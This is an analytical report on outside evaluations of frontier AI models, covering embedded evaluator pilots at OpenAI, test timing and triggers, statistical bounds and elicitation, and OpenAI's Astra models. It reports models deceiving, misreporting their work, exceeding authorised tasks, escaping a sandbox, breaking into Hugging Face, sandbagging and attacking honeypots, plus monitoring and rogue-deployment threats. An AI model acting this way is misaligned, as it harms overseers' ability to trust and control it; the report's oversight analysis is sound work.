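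Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, they will do 24 months of labour, compared with about six weeks in the July pilot. Apollo Research will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

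METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, training software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it can accidentally reward cheating. METR may set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have agreed only preliminarily on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

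Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests to judge models that nobody outside the company has seen. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so in the Frontier Model Forum's terms this work is closer to supplementation than to a check on the company's claims. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism on his blog, thezvi, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

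| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Unclear | Size unclear; OpenAI approves each member | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Unclear |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Subversion by models, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
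| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Staff and attestation | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo needs an attestation or its own proof to publish what they say | Unclear | Approved staff; attestation unclear | Unclear |
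| Redactions | Limited categories, which METR may publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports | Unclear | A report on released models only | Some findings |

The attestation rule gives OpenAI considerable control over what employees can contribute. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either confirm it independently, perhaps from logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

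The rule sensibly lets a company correct an employee's errors before publication. But the company may also learn roughly what an employee told the evaluator, and in a small team it might guess who it was. Employees who aren't on the approved list have even more reason for caution, because if one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. People who want to report something embarrassing will probably be the most reluctant to go through that process.

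Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives some protection against a misleading report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for this simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its findings. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

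Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of an OpenAI agreement with an outside evaluator. Transluce can request further access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. It will document these conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. The pilot's six weeks contain about 30 working days before holidays, which meets the 20 or more that AEF-1 describes as often necessary.

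If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, even if the public doesn't.

The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. If that model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, the committee would know, but the public report would cover only the released models. Transluce may say publicly that restrictions affected its conclusions, but readers couldn't tell from that how serious the problem was.

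### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Its statement is better evidence than a critic's complaint, because Transluce knows the terms of its access and has an interest in keeping a good relationship with OpenAI.

Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators can read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. METR had proposed in October that people studying unreleased models should ideally get the same code and infrastructure as employees working on similar questions.

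Sharper criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason for their dismissal was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. When he asked colleagues why they had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised, "nobody had a good answer".

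Former employees in a dispute with a company aren't neutral witnesses, but their main criticism rests on published terms that anyone can check. The dismissals may also have made the three researchers' former colleagues less willing to speak freely to outsiders, whether or not OpenAI was right about the three.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations don't have standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

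A short pilot is a reasonable way to test which security procedures work, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had announced much freer terms for METR a month earlier. OpenAI could have adopted similar terms for one evaluator while testing narrower ones with the others. On the published evidence, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised.

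None of OpenAI's four assessments is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi also points out. The compulsory audit in Illinois will examine this from 2028. The auditor may learn less than Apollo does about how OpenAI's models behave, but OpenAI won't be able to exclude its compliance from the audit.

Time also limits what evaluators learn. METR and Redwood originally had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. After noticing gaps in the data, they returned twice, spending six days there in total, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

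### What METR's reviews of risk reports add

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk. A reviewer of this kind can assess whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion without repeating every test, and it can see evidence that the public can't.

The first such review, by METR (2025), covered a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would secretly undermine its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, some unredacted, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR marked the conclusions that this private evidence had influenced, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

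METR also had its own evidence, having already measured the time horizons of several Claude models. A model's time horizon is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic couldn't choose or adjust these measurements. If a company claimed that a model was too weak to carry out a long, complicated plan, a reviewer with such data could check the claim against a test the company hadn't designed.

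METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether models could automate AI research and greatly speed it up. Anthropic had relied substantially on its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used its models. The report summarised the survey's results, but not all the underlying evidence was public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations.

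METR assessed, among other things, whether the report gave adequate information to support each of its major claims, which is a different question from whether the claims are true. A company might be right that its model can't yet do a researcher's job and still publish too little for anyone else to reach that conclusion. A reviewer who separates the two questions can tell the company to produce better evidence without having to show that the model is dangerous.

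The review had limits that more access to the model alone wouldn't have removed. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't judge whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence. A reviewer who sees only what the developer selects may also miss a result that contradicts the argument. METR's newer access at Anthropic should reduce this problem, because its staff can look for such results themselves.

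An outside evaluator can also compare companies, which the companies can't easily do themselves because they don't share their internal evidence with each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on private evidence from four developers. It concluded that their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate outside the company's control, but not to make them very hard to stop. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026, which would show whether the agents have become harder to stop.

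METR states the scope of its work more clearly than many press reports do. For example, its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and explicitly excludes an assessment of its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. A headline saying that METR had "evaluated" the model would be true, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that METR had found the model trustworthy.

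## When models are evaluated

The date of a test affects what its result means, because developers keep training their models, connecting them to new tools and giving them to new groups of people. Even an evaluator with excellent access to a model can reach a conclusion that no longer holds three months later. Early tests leave the most time to prevent harm, but there is less to examine. Later tests show more of what the model does, but some harm may already have happened.

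### From the training plan to the aftermath of an incident

Before a training run starts, the developer can test its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which a model runs code, by attacking it and checking that the monitoring software raises an alarm. This is the only time it can find a hole in the sandbox before a more capable model is inside. It can also train smaller models and watch how they behave. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company doing this in August while it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A larger model may still do things that the smaller ones didn't, so good results at this stage are only mildly reassuring. But a developer that cancels the run at this stage can prevent every harm the model might have caused.

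During training, evaluators can compare checkpoints to see roughly when a behaviour appeared. If one checkpoint reports its work honestly and the next reports abandoned tasks as finished, the cause probably lies in the training between them. Testing only the finished model couldn't date the change as closely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across training steps, partly to decide whether to continue or modify a run. OpenAI also continuously monitors its more capable models when they use tools in training, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs.

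By this stage, someone could steal the model, and the model may be able to do damage itself. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network fault to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report. Testing carries similar risks. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

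Testing before internal deployment is the last chance to find problems before employees give the model real work. Evaluators can examine how the model behaves with the company's own tools, which at OpenAI can include its Slack, its code and wider internet access. A model's habit of deleting files does little harm in a sandbox but could do serious damage in the company's main code repository. Once employees are using the model, the developer may be unable to undo what it has changed or sent out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also warns that widely used internal systems might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

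Shortly before release, evaluators can test the finished model with the filters and tools that the public will get. This is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability away from outsiders, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the months of internal use before it.

A developer can see what a large and varied public does with a model only after releasing it. Some risks depend so much on context that evaluators can assess them meaningfully only in a finished application, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) told NIST. Real use also shows how well earlier tests predicted a model's behavior. OpenAI studied models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to check, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing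 them. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would misbehave. A developer that finds a serious problem after release can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't take back help the model has already given or recall weights it has published.

A major change to a model can invalidate earlier test results. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state "obsolescence criteria" in advance, meaning the conditions under which a finding lapses, such as substantial fine-tuning, new system components or a new deployment context. These criteria help people who weren't involved in the test judge whether its findings still apply. For example, a bank that connects a chatbot to its payment system could see that the chatbot's safety report doesn't cover this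 use. Evaluators can also isolate the effect of a change by testing the old and new versions side by side, but if the new version is already live, its users have already been exposed to any problems the change introduced.

After an incident, investigators can find out what the model did under real conditions and turn the failure into a new test, which the developer can use to prevent a repetition. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and that it now claims it can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds. A rule that requires retesting after an incident must also define an incident, because a broad definition could keep a developer testing almost constantly. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed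 a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

### Why release has become a weaker dividing line

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, external evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment and from outside the developer, but many risks depend on how developers use models internally.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that employees had limited access to the model and that OpenAI credits it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The persistence that made the model good at mathematics also gave it more opportunities to act without permission. It failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment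 tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, changed the training, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control.

OpenAI's partial explanation is that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks resemble real ones in kind and length. Length matters because a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of ignoring an instruction at each step, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in about 5 per cent of 50-step tests but in about 86 per cent of 2,000-step tasks. An evaluator who ran ten of the short tests would probably see no failures.

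OpenAI reports that improving the model on tests derived from these incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company itself and doesn't show how the model would behave in situations that have not yet gone wrong. OpenAI also concludes that the episode supports "iterative deployment", in which a company widens access gradually and learns from each step. Limited use did reveal the failures, but the episode supports testing before internal use just as strongly. A law that applied only at release would not have required any test of this model before employees started working with it.

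OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the development requirement had practical consequences.

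In September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those in other safety-critical industries, a "north star", but concedes that AI's complexity makes equal rigour difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have applied to the July model once employees had access to it.

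The proposal moves the decision earlier, when the developer can still prevent nearly all the harm. But "before continuing" suggests that a run may already be under way when someone reviews the documents. A company that has paid for half a run has a stronger reason to accept a weak argument than one that hasn't started, and under these guidelines OpenAI would judge its own argument.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills much of the gap by dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company's first embedded evaluations also focus on models "during training and internal use", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

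*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory delay to prevent hasty reviews. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after filing, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that also blocked training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. The auditor could allow early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

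Managers under pressure couldn't shorten a fixed delay, and compliance would be easy to check because a changed model has a different hash. But a developer might run poor tests for ten days, or finish good ones in three and wait another week unnecessarily. A fixed delay therefore works best alongside a standard for the tests.

### What triggers a test in the company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically provide for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it. The policies differ much more on what triggers an evaluation. A developer can base the timing of tests on the calendar, computing power, a jump in ability or a change in deployment.

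Early frameworks relied heavily on "effective compute", a measure of training computation adjusted for improvements in efficiency. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's set the threshold at a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced these figures with regular tests of its most powerful models and further tests of any model with an exceptional increase in capability. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no compute threshold for testing either.

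| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A Risk Report every three to six months | A check at least every six months on whether reports on its most capable models need updating |
| Jump in ability | A separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Extra safeguards at the High and Critical levels |
| Internal deployment | An analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A safety review before the model enters this stage |
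| Release | No Risk Report for each release | A safety review, and published findings with each frontier release |
| Change to a model or its use | No separate trigger in the rules on Risk Reports | A revised report if further training changes its capabilities or new integrations increase the risk |

OpenAI's six-monthly check and its rule on changed models come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote mainly to meet European and Californian requirements. Both provisions, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises, closely follow the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish findings with each frontier release.

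The two companies have complementary weaknesses. OpenAI now reviews a model before employees use it, but ties publication of its findings to the model's release, so outsiders may know nothing about a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic promises to tell the public about a risky internal model within 30 days, but that period starts when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be some time after employees begin using it. Its next Risk Report must review whether decisions to deploy such models internally look reasonable in hindsight, which may make managers more careful but can't reverse a bad decision. Anthropic also decides what counts as "significantly" greater risk, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that its reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

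Anthropic's rule avoids a problem with the EU Code's exemption for similar models, which can let small improvements add up without a new analysis. The company compares each new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, so small improvements without a published analysis accumulate until a new one is due.

Any trigger based on a jump in ability is somewhat circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn that it needs testing. A trigger based on computing power avoids this problem, since the company knows how much it has used. But a short period of clever training can add a lot of ability with little computation, so computing power is a worse guide than it once was. It probably makes sense to run a simple automated test at frequent, fixed intervals and a thorough one whenever the simple test shows a jump. The EU's Code has this structure, though it lets developers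 choose the intervals.

### How long evaluators get

Even a well-timed test can be too short, and patchy evidence suggests that testing windows have shrunk. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to successive versions for "several months", according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes how critics accused the company at about the same time of lowering safety standards to release models faster and of publishing safety reports late. SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026, which fits the pattern of shorter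 testing windows.

These cases don't establish a trend. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people, and several months of testing changing versions of GPT-4o isn't the same as several months of testing the final one. Outsiders can't calculate a typical testing period either, because most of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed nothing about access or resources, a category that includes time. Their interviews also turned up a wish for guidance on timeframes, which fits with evaluators having to negotiate the length of each test from scratch.

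OpenAI's point about automation is fair for familiar tests, since rerunning a working benchmark on a new model might take an afternoon. Automation helps much less with long tasks. If a single run lasts three days, an evaluator with four business days can run a hundred copies in parallel, but can't study the results, improve the elicitation and try again. And if a test reveals a fault the day before release, the developer has to either accept an expensive delay to fix it or release the model with the fault.

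GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. An evaluator already inside the company doesn't have to spend the first days of every test getting accounts and learning the systems, and can start testing a checkpoint weeks before the final version exists. This would relieve the time pressure better than a longer window before each release, if the evaluator has enough staff to keep up.

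### The shelf life of a result

How often to retest depends on how fast abilities grow. If an ability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. Turning this around, a retest is due after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*f*)

months to catch growth by a factor of *f*. If *T* is 4, twofold growth takes 4 months and fourfold growth takes 8.

| Age of the result | How far the newest models have moved ahead, if *T* = 4 months |
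|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 8 months | 4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |

A developer can use the formula to schedule its tests. Suppose its best model can complete programming tasks that take a person 10 hours, and the company has decided it needs stronger safeguards at 40 hours. That limit is four times the current level, so a model could reach it in 8 months. If a proper test takes one month and the safeguards take two more to build, the next test has to start within five months.

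Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the old one could therefore be about seven months out of date, and by the formula above, abilities would have grown about 3.4 times in that period. Anthropic's extra analyses of much more capable models exist to cover this gap. The same formula can estimate the effect of a compulsory delay. Under annawang's 10-day delay, the company's best model would be about 6 per cent more capable than the models its employees work with, and under a 90-day delay it would be about 1.7 times as capable. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to assist AI research, in which case the best model would be nearly five times as capable as those assisting.

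The calculation assumes a steady doubling time and a measure that can double repeatedly, such as task length. A benchmark score of 60 per cent can't double, because the maximum is 100. The calculation also requires the tested ability to grow at the assumed rate, but a model's skill in virology may improve much more slowly than its skill in programming. The growth comes mostly from new models and better tools, so a result for an unchanged model in an unchanged product can stay valid for much longer. The first measurement must also be accurate. If poor elicitation made the model look half as capable as it was, the developer has already lost one doubling, or four months, of its margin.

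The steady doubling time is probably the least safe of these assumptions, because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign of automated AI research. If such a doubling cut *T* from 4 months to 2, a six-month-old result would lag by a factor of 8 instead of 2.8, and a developer would have to test every three months to keep the lag at 2.8.

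## What the evaluation is for

The decision an evaluation informs determines how recent the results must be and what kind of evidence the evaluator should collect. A six-month-old score may be recent enough for a newspaper article about the pace of AI, but a company that plans to release a new model next week needs a test of that model. Many rules don't specify which decision the evaluation should inform.

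*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes much of the confusion about benchmarks to treating different aims as interchangeable. An engineer who has changed a model's training data reruns a test to see whether anything broke, so a sudden drop matters much more than the score itself. A customer wants a ranking. A scientist wants to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, which is less reliable because such abilities have no accepted definition, even in humans. All three may run the same benchmark, but none would learn from it whether the model is safe to release.

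Laws and company policies add further purposes, which need different evidence again:

| Purpose | What the evaluator has to find out | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Tests of the finished product and its safeguards, plus an estimate of who might misuse it | A ranking against competitors |
| Placing a model in a legal class | Which side of a legal line the model is on | A measurement on which two officials would agree | An expert's general impression |
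| Choosing safeguards | How the model could cause harm and what would stop it | Repeated attacks on each safeguard | A score for dangerous ability alone |
| Checking a developer's claim | Whether a particular statement is true | A repeat of the developer's test, or its records | A test of something the developer never claimed |
| Informing the public | How models behave and how they compare | The same tests on several models, with published conditions | A confidential report |
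| Investigating an incident | What happened and why | Logs, transcripts and the exact version involved | A benchmark run on a later version |

When an evaluation decides which legal class a model belongs to, it matters more that people can agree on the result than that the measure captures fine differences between models. Training computation, which California's SB 53 uses, suits this purpose better than a test of hacking skill, because lawyers could dispute whether the tester had tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability.

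Checking a developer's claims is also fairly manageable. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) notes that such checks suit yes-or-no findings, and that American consumer protection law often already provides remedies for false claims. However, a cautious developer can limit what there is to check by claiming very little.

The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three ways regulators could use evaluations by how workable they were in 2024. Exploring a subject to inform policy came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing models before sale last. This order makes sense because a misleading result does less harm when an official is only exploring a subject than when it leads an official to license a dangerous model. A company deciding whether to release its own model faces much the same risk as the licensing official, but it also wants to release the model.

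### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One success is enough to show that a model can do a dangerous task, unless it memorised the answer in training. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it might succeed on the next attempt, with a better prompt, or with a tool the evaluator didn't provide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

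Repeating the test helps, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that would still produce *n* straight failures 5 per cent of the time, the evaluator sets that expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

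This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate after *n* attempts without a success.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four, though they may look convincing in a report. Even a hundred failures give little reassurance if the person misusing the model can keep trying. A model with a 3 per cent success rate will succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 95 per cent of the time. This matters most where an attacker can easily tell when an attempt has succeeded, as with attack code that either opens the system or doesn't.

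The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10 hacking tasks, runs each one 10 times and sees no successes in the 100 attempts. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add almost no information. For predicting how the model will do on an eleventh task, the evaluator has only 10 results, and the upper bound on its success rate is 26 per cent instead of 3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore asks for enough different scenarios to sample the important ones, including attackers at different levels of skill.

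### Why weak elicitation makes the bound misleading

The bound applies only to the set-up that the evaluator used. Suppose a model never succeeds with the evaluator's plain prompts, but succeeds 40 per cent of the time when it has a debugger and can correct its mistakes. After 100 failures with the plain prompts, the evaluator reports an upper bound of 3 per cent on the success rate. That bound is correct for the plain prompts but far too low for a criminal who uses the second set-up. Another 900 failures would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent and make the report look more rigorous, but it would still greatly underestimate the criminal's success rate.

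*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation affected results on certain tasks for AI agents much more than differences between model versions did.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* therefore recommends giving red teams a version of the model that doesn't need jailbreaking and letting them add whatever an attacker could foreseeably add, such as fine-tuning for biology or plug-in tools for hacking. It also calls for ways to detect sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose. The formula can't distinguish this from inability, even after a thousand failures.

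Company policies can be weak on how to elicit a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to run in-depth tests, with fine-tuning and tools, if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The assessment gave the developer 50 per cent for its reasoning on elicitation, partly because the policy didn't link its methods to what real attackers would do. Weak elicitation in the preliminary tests could also hide hazardous capabilities, so that the developer never runs the in-depth tests.

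Ruling a danger in is hard because evaluators often can't test for it directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of bioweapons. Researchers can't check whether an amateur could build one with AI, but they can check whether AI helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process. A positive result shows only that the model helps with the test.

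Evaluators will therefore often be unable to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability, and what the developer must do in the meantime depends on the default. If the developer has to add safeguards only once tests prove the ability, it can carry on as normal while the evidence is unclear. If it has to add them unless tests rule the ability out, it must do so straight away.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

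OpenAI has used the stricter default at least twice for cybersecurity. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model (GPT-5.3-Codex) as "High" for the first time. In August it took a similar precaution with Astra at the next level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out Critical abilities after a few days of tests and expert assessments, so it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

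A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the danger was real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes increasingly convincing evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that contamination might have inflated the score. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days, which it could hardly have memorised. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and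 went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

These successes are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but they don't quite meet the first definition, which requires "many" systems and flaws of every severity. The post describes only a few targets. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have relied on the second definition. The classification is more believable because it came with delays to Astra's development and release, although a company can also benefit from telling customers that its new model is very powerful.

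Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The Preparedness Framework allows such a release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and showing that they do requires separate evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then makes a recommendation that senior management can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

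The published evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret than the evidence of danger. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has further layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, which should catch many such people. But whoever decides on release needs to know how often a persistent attacker would get past all the layers together.

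OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face and added "honeypots", tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is a big improvement, but the post doesn't state how many tests OpenAI ran, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. The upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, would be 14 per cent with 20 tests and 1 per cent with 300.

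Astra soon did worse on a different test. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that the target relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The attacks were simulated, but the result shows that a model with no failures on one kind of temptation can still fail on another.

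### A model held back because of its behaviour

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

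The model had become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, presumably because a persistent model finishes more of its work but is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI thus released a model that it had placed in its most dangerous cyber class and held back one that misreported its own work. These decisions are consistent because a company can use filters and restricted access to keep a dangerous ability away from most users, but those measures do little for an honest user whose assistant takes actions nobody requested and then misreports them. Monitoring might catch some of these cases, but changing the model is more reliable.

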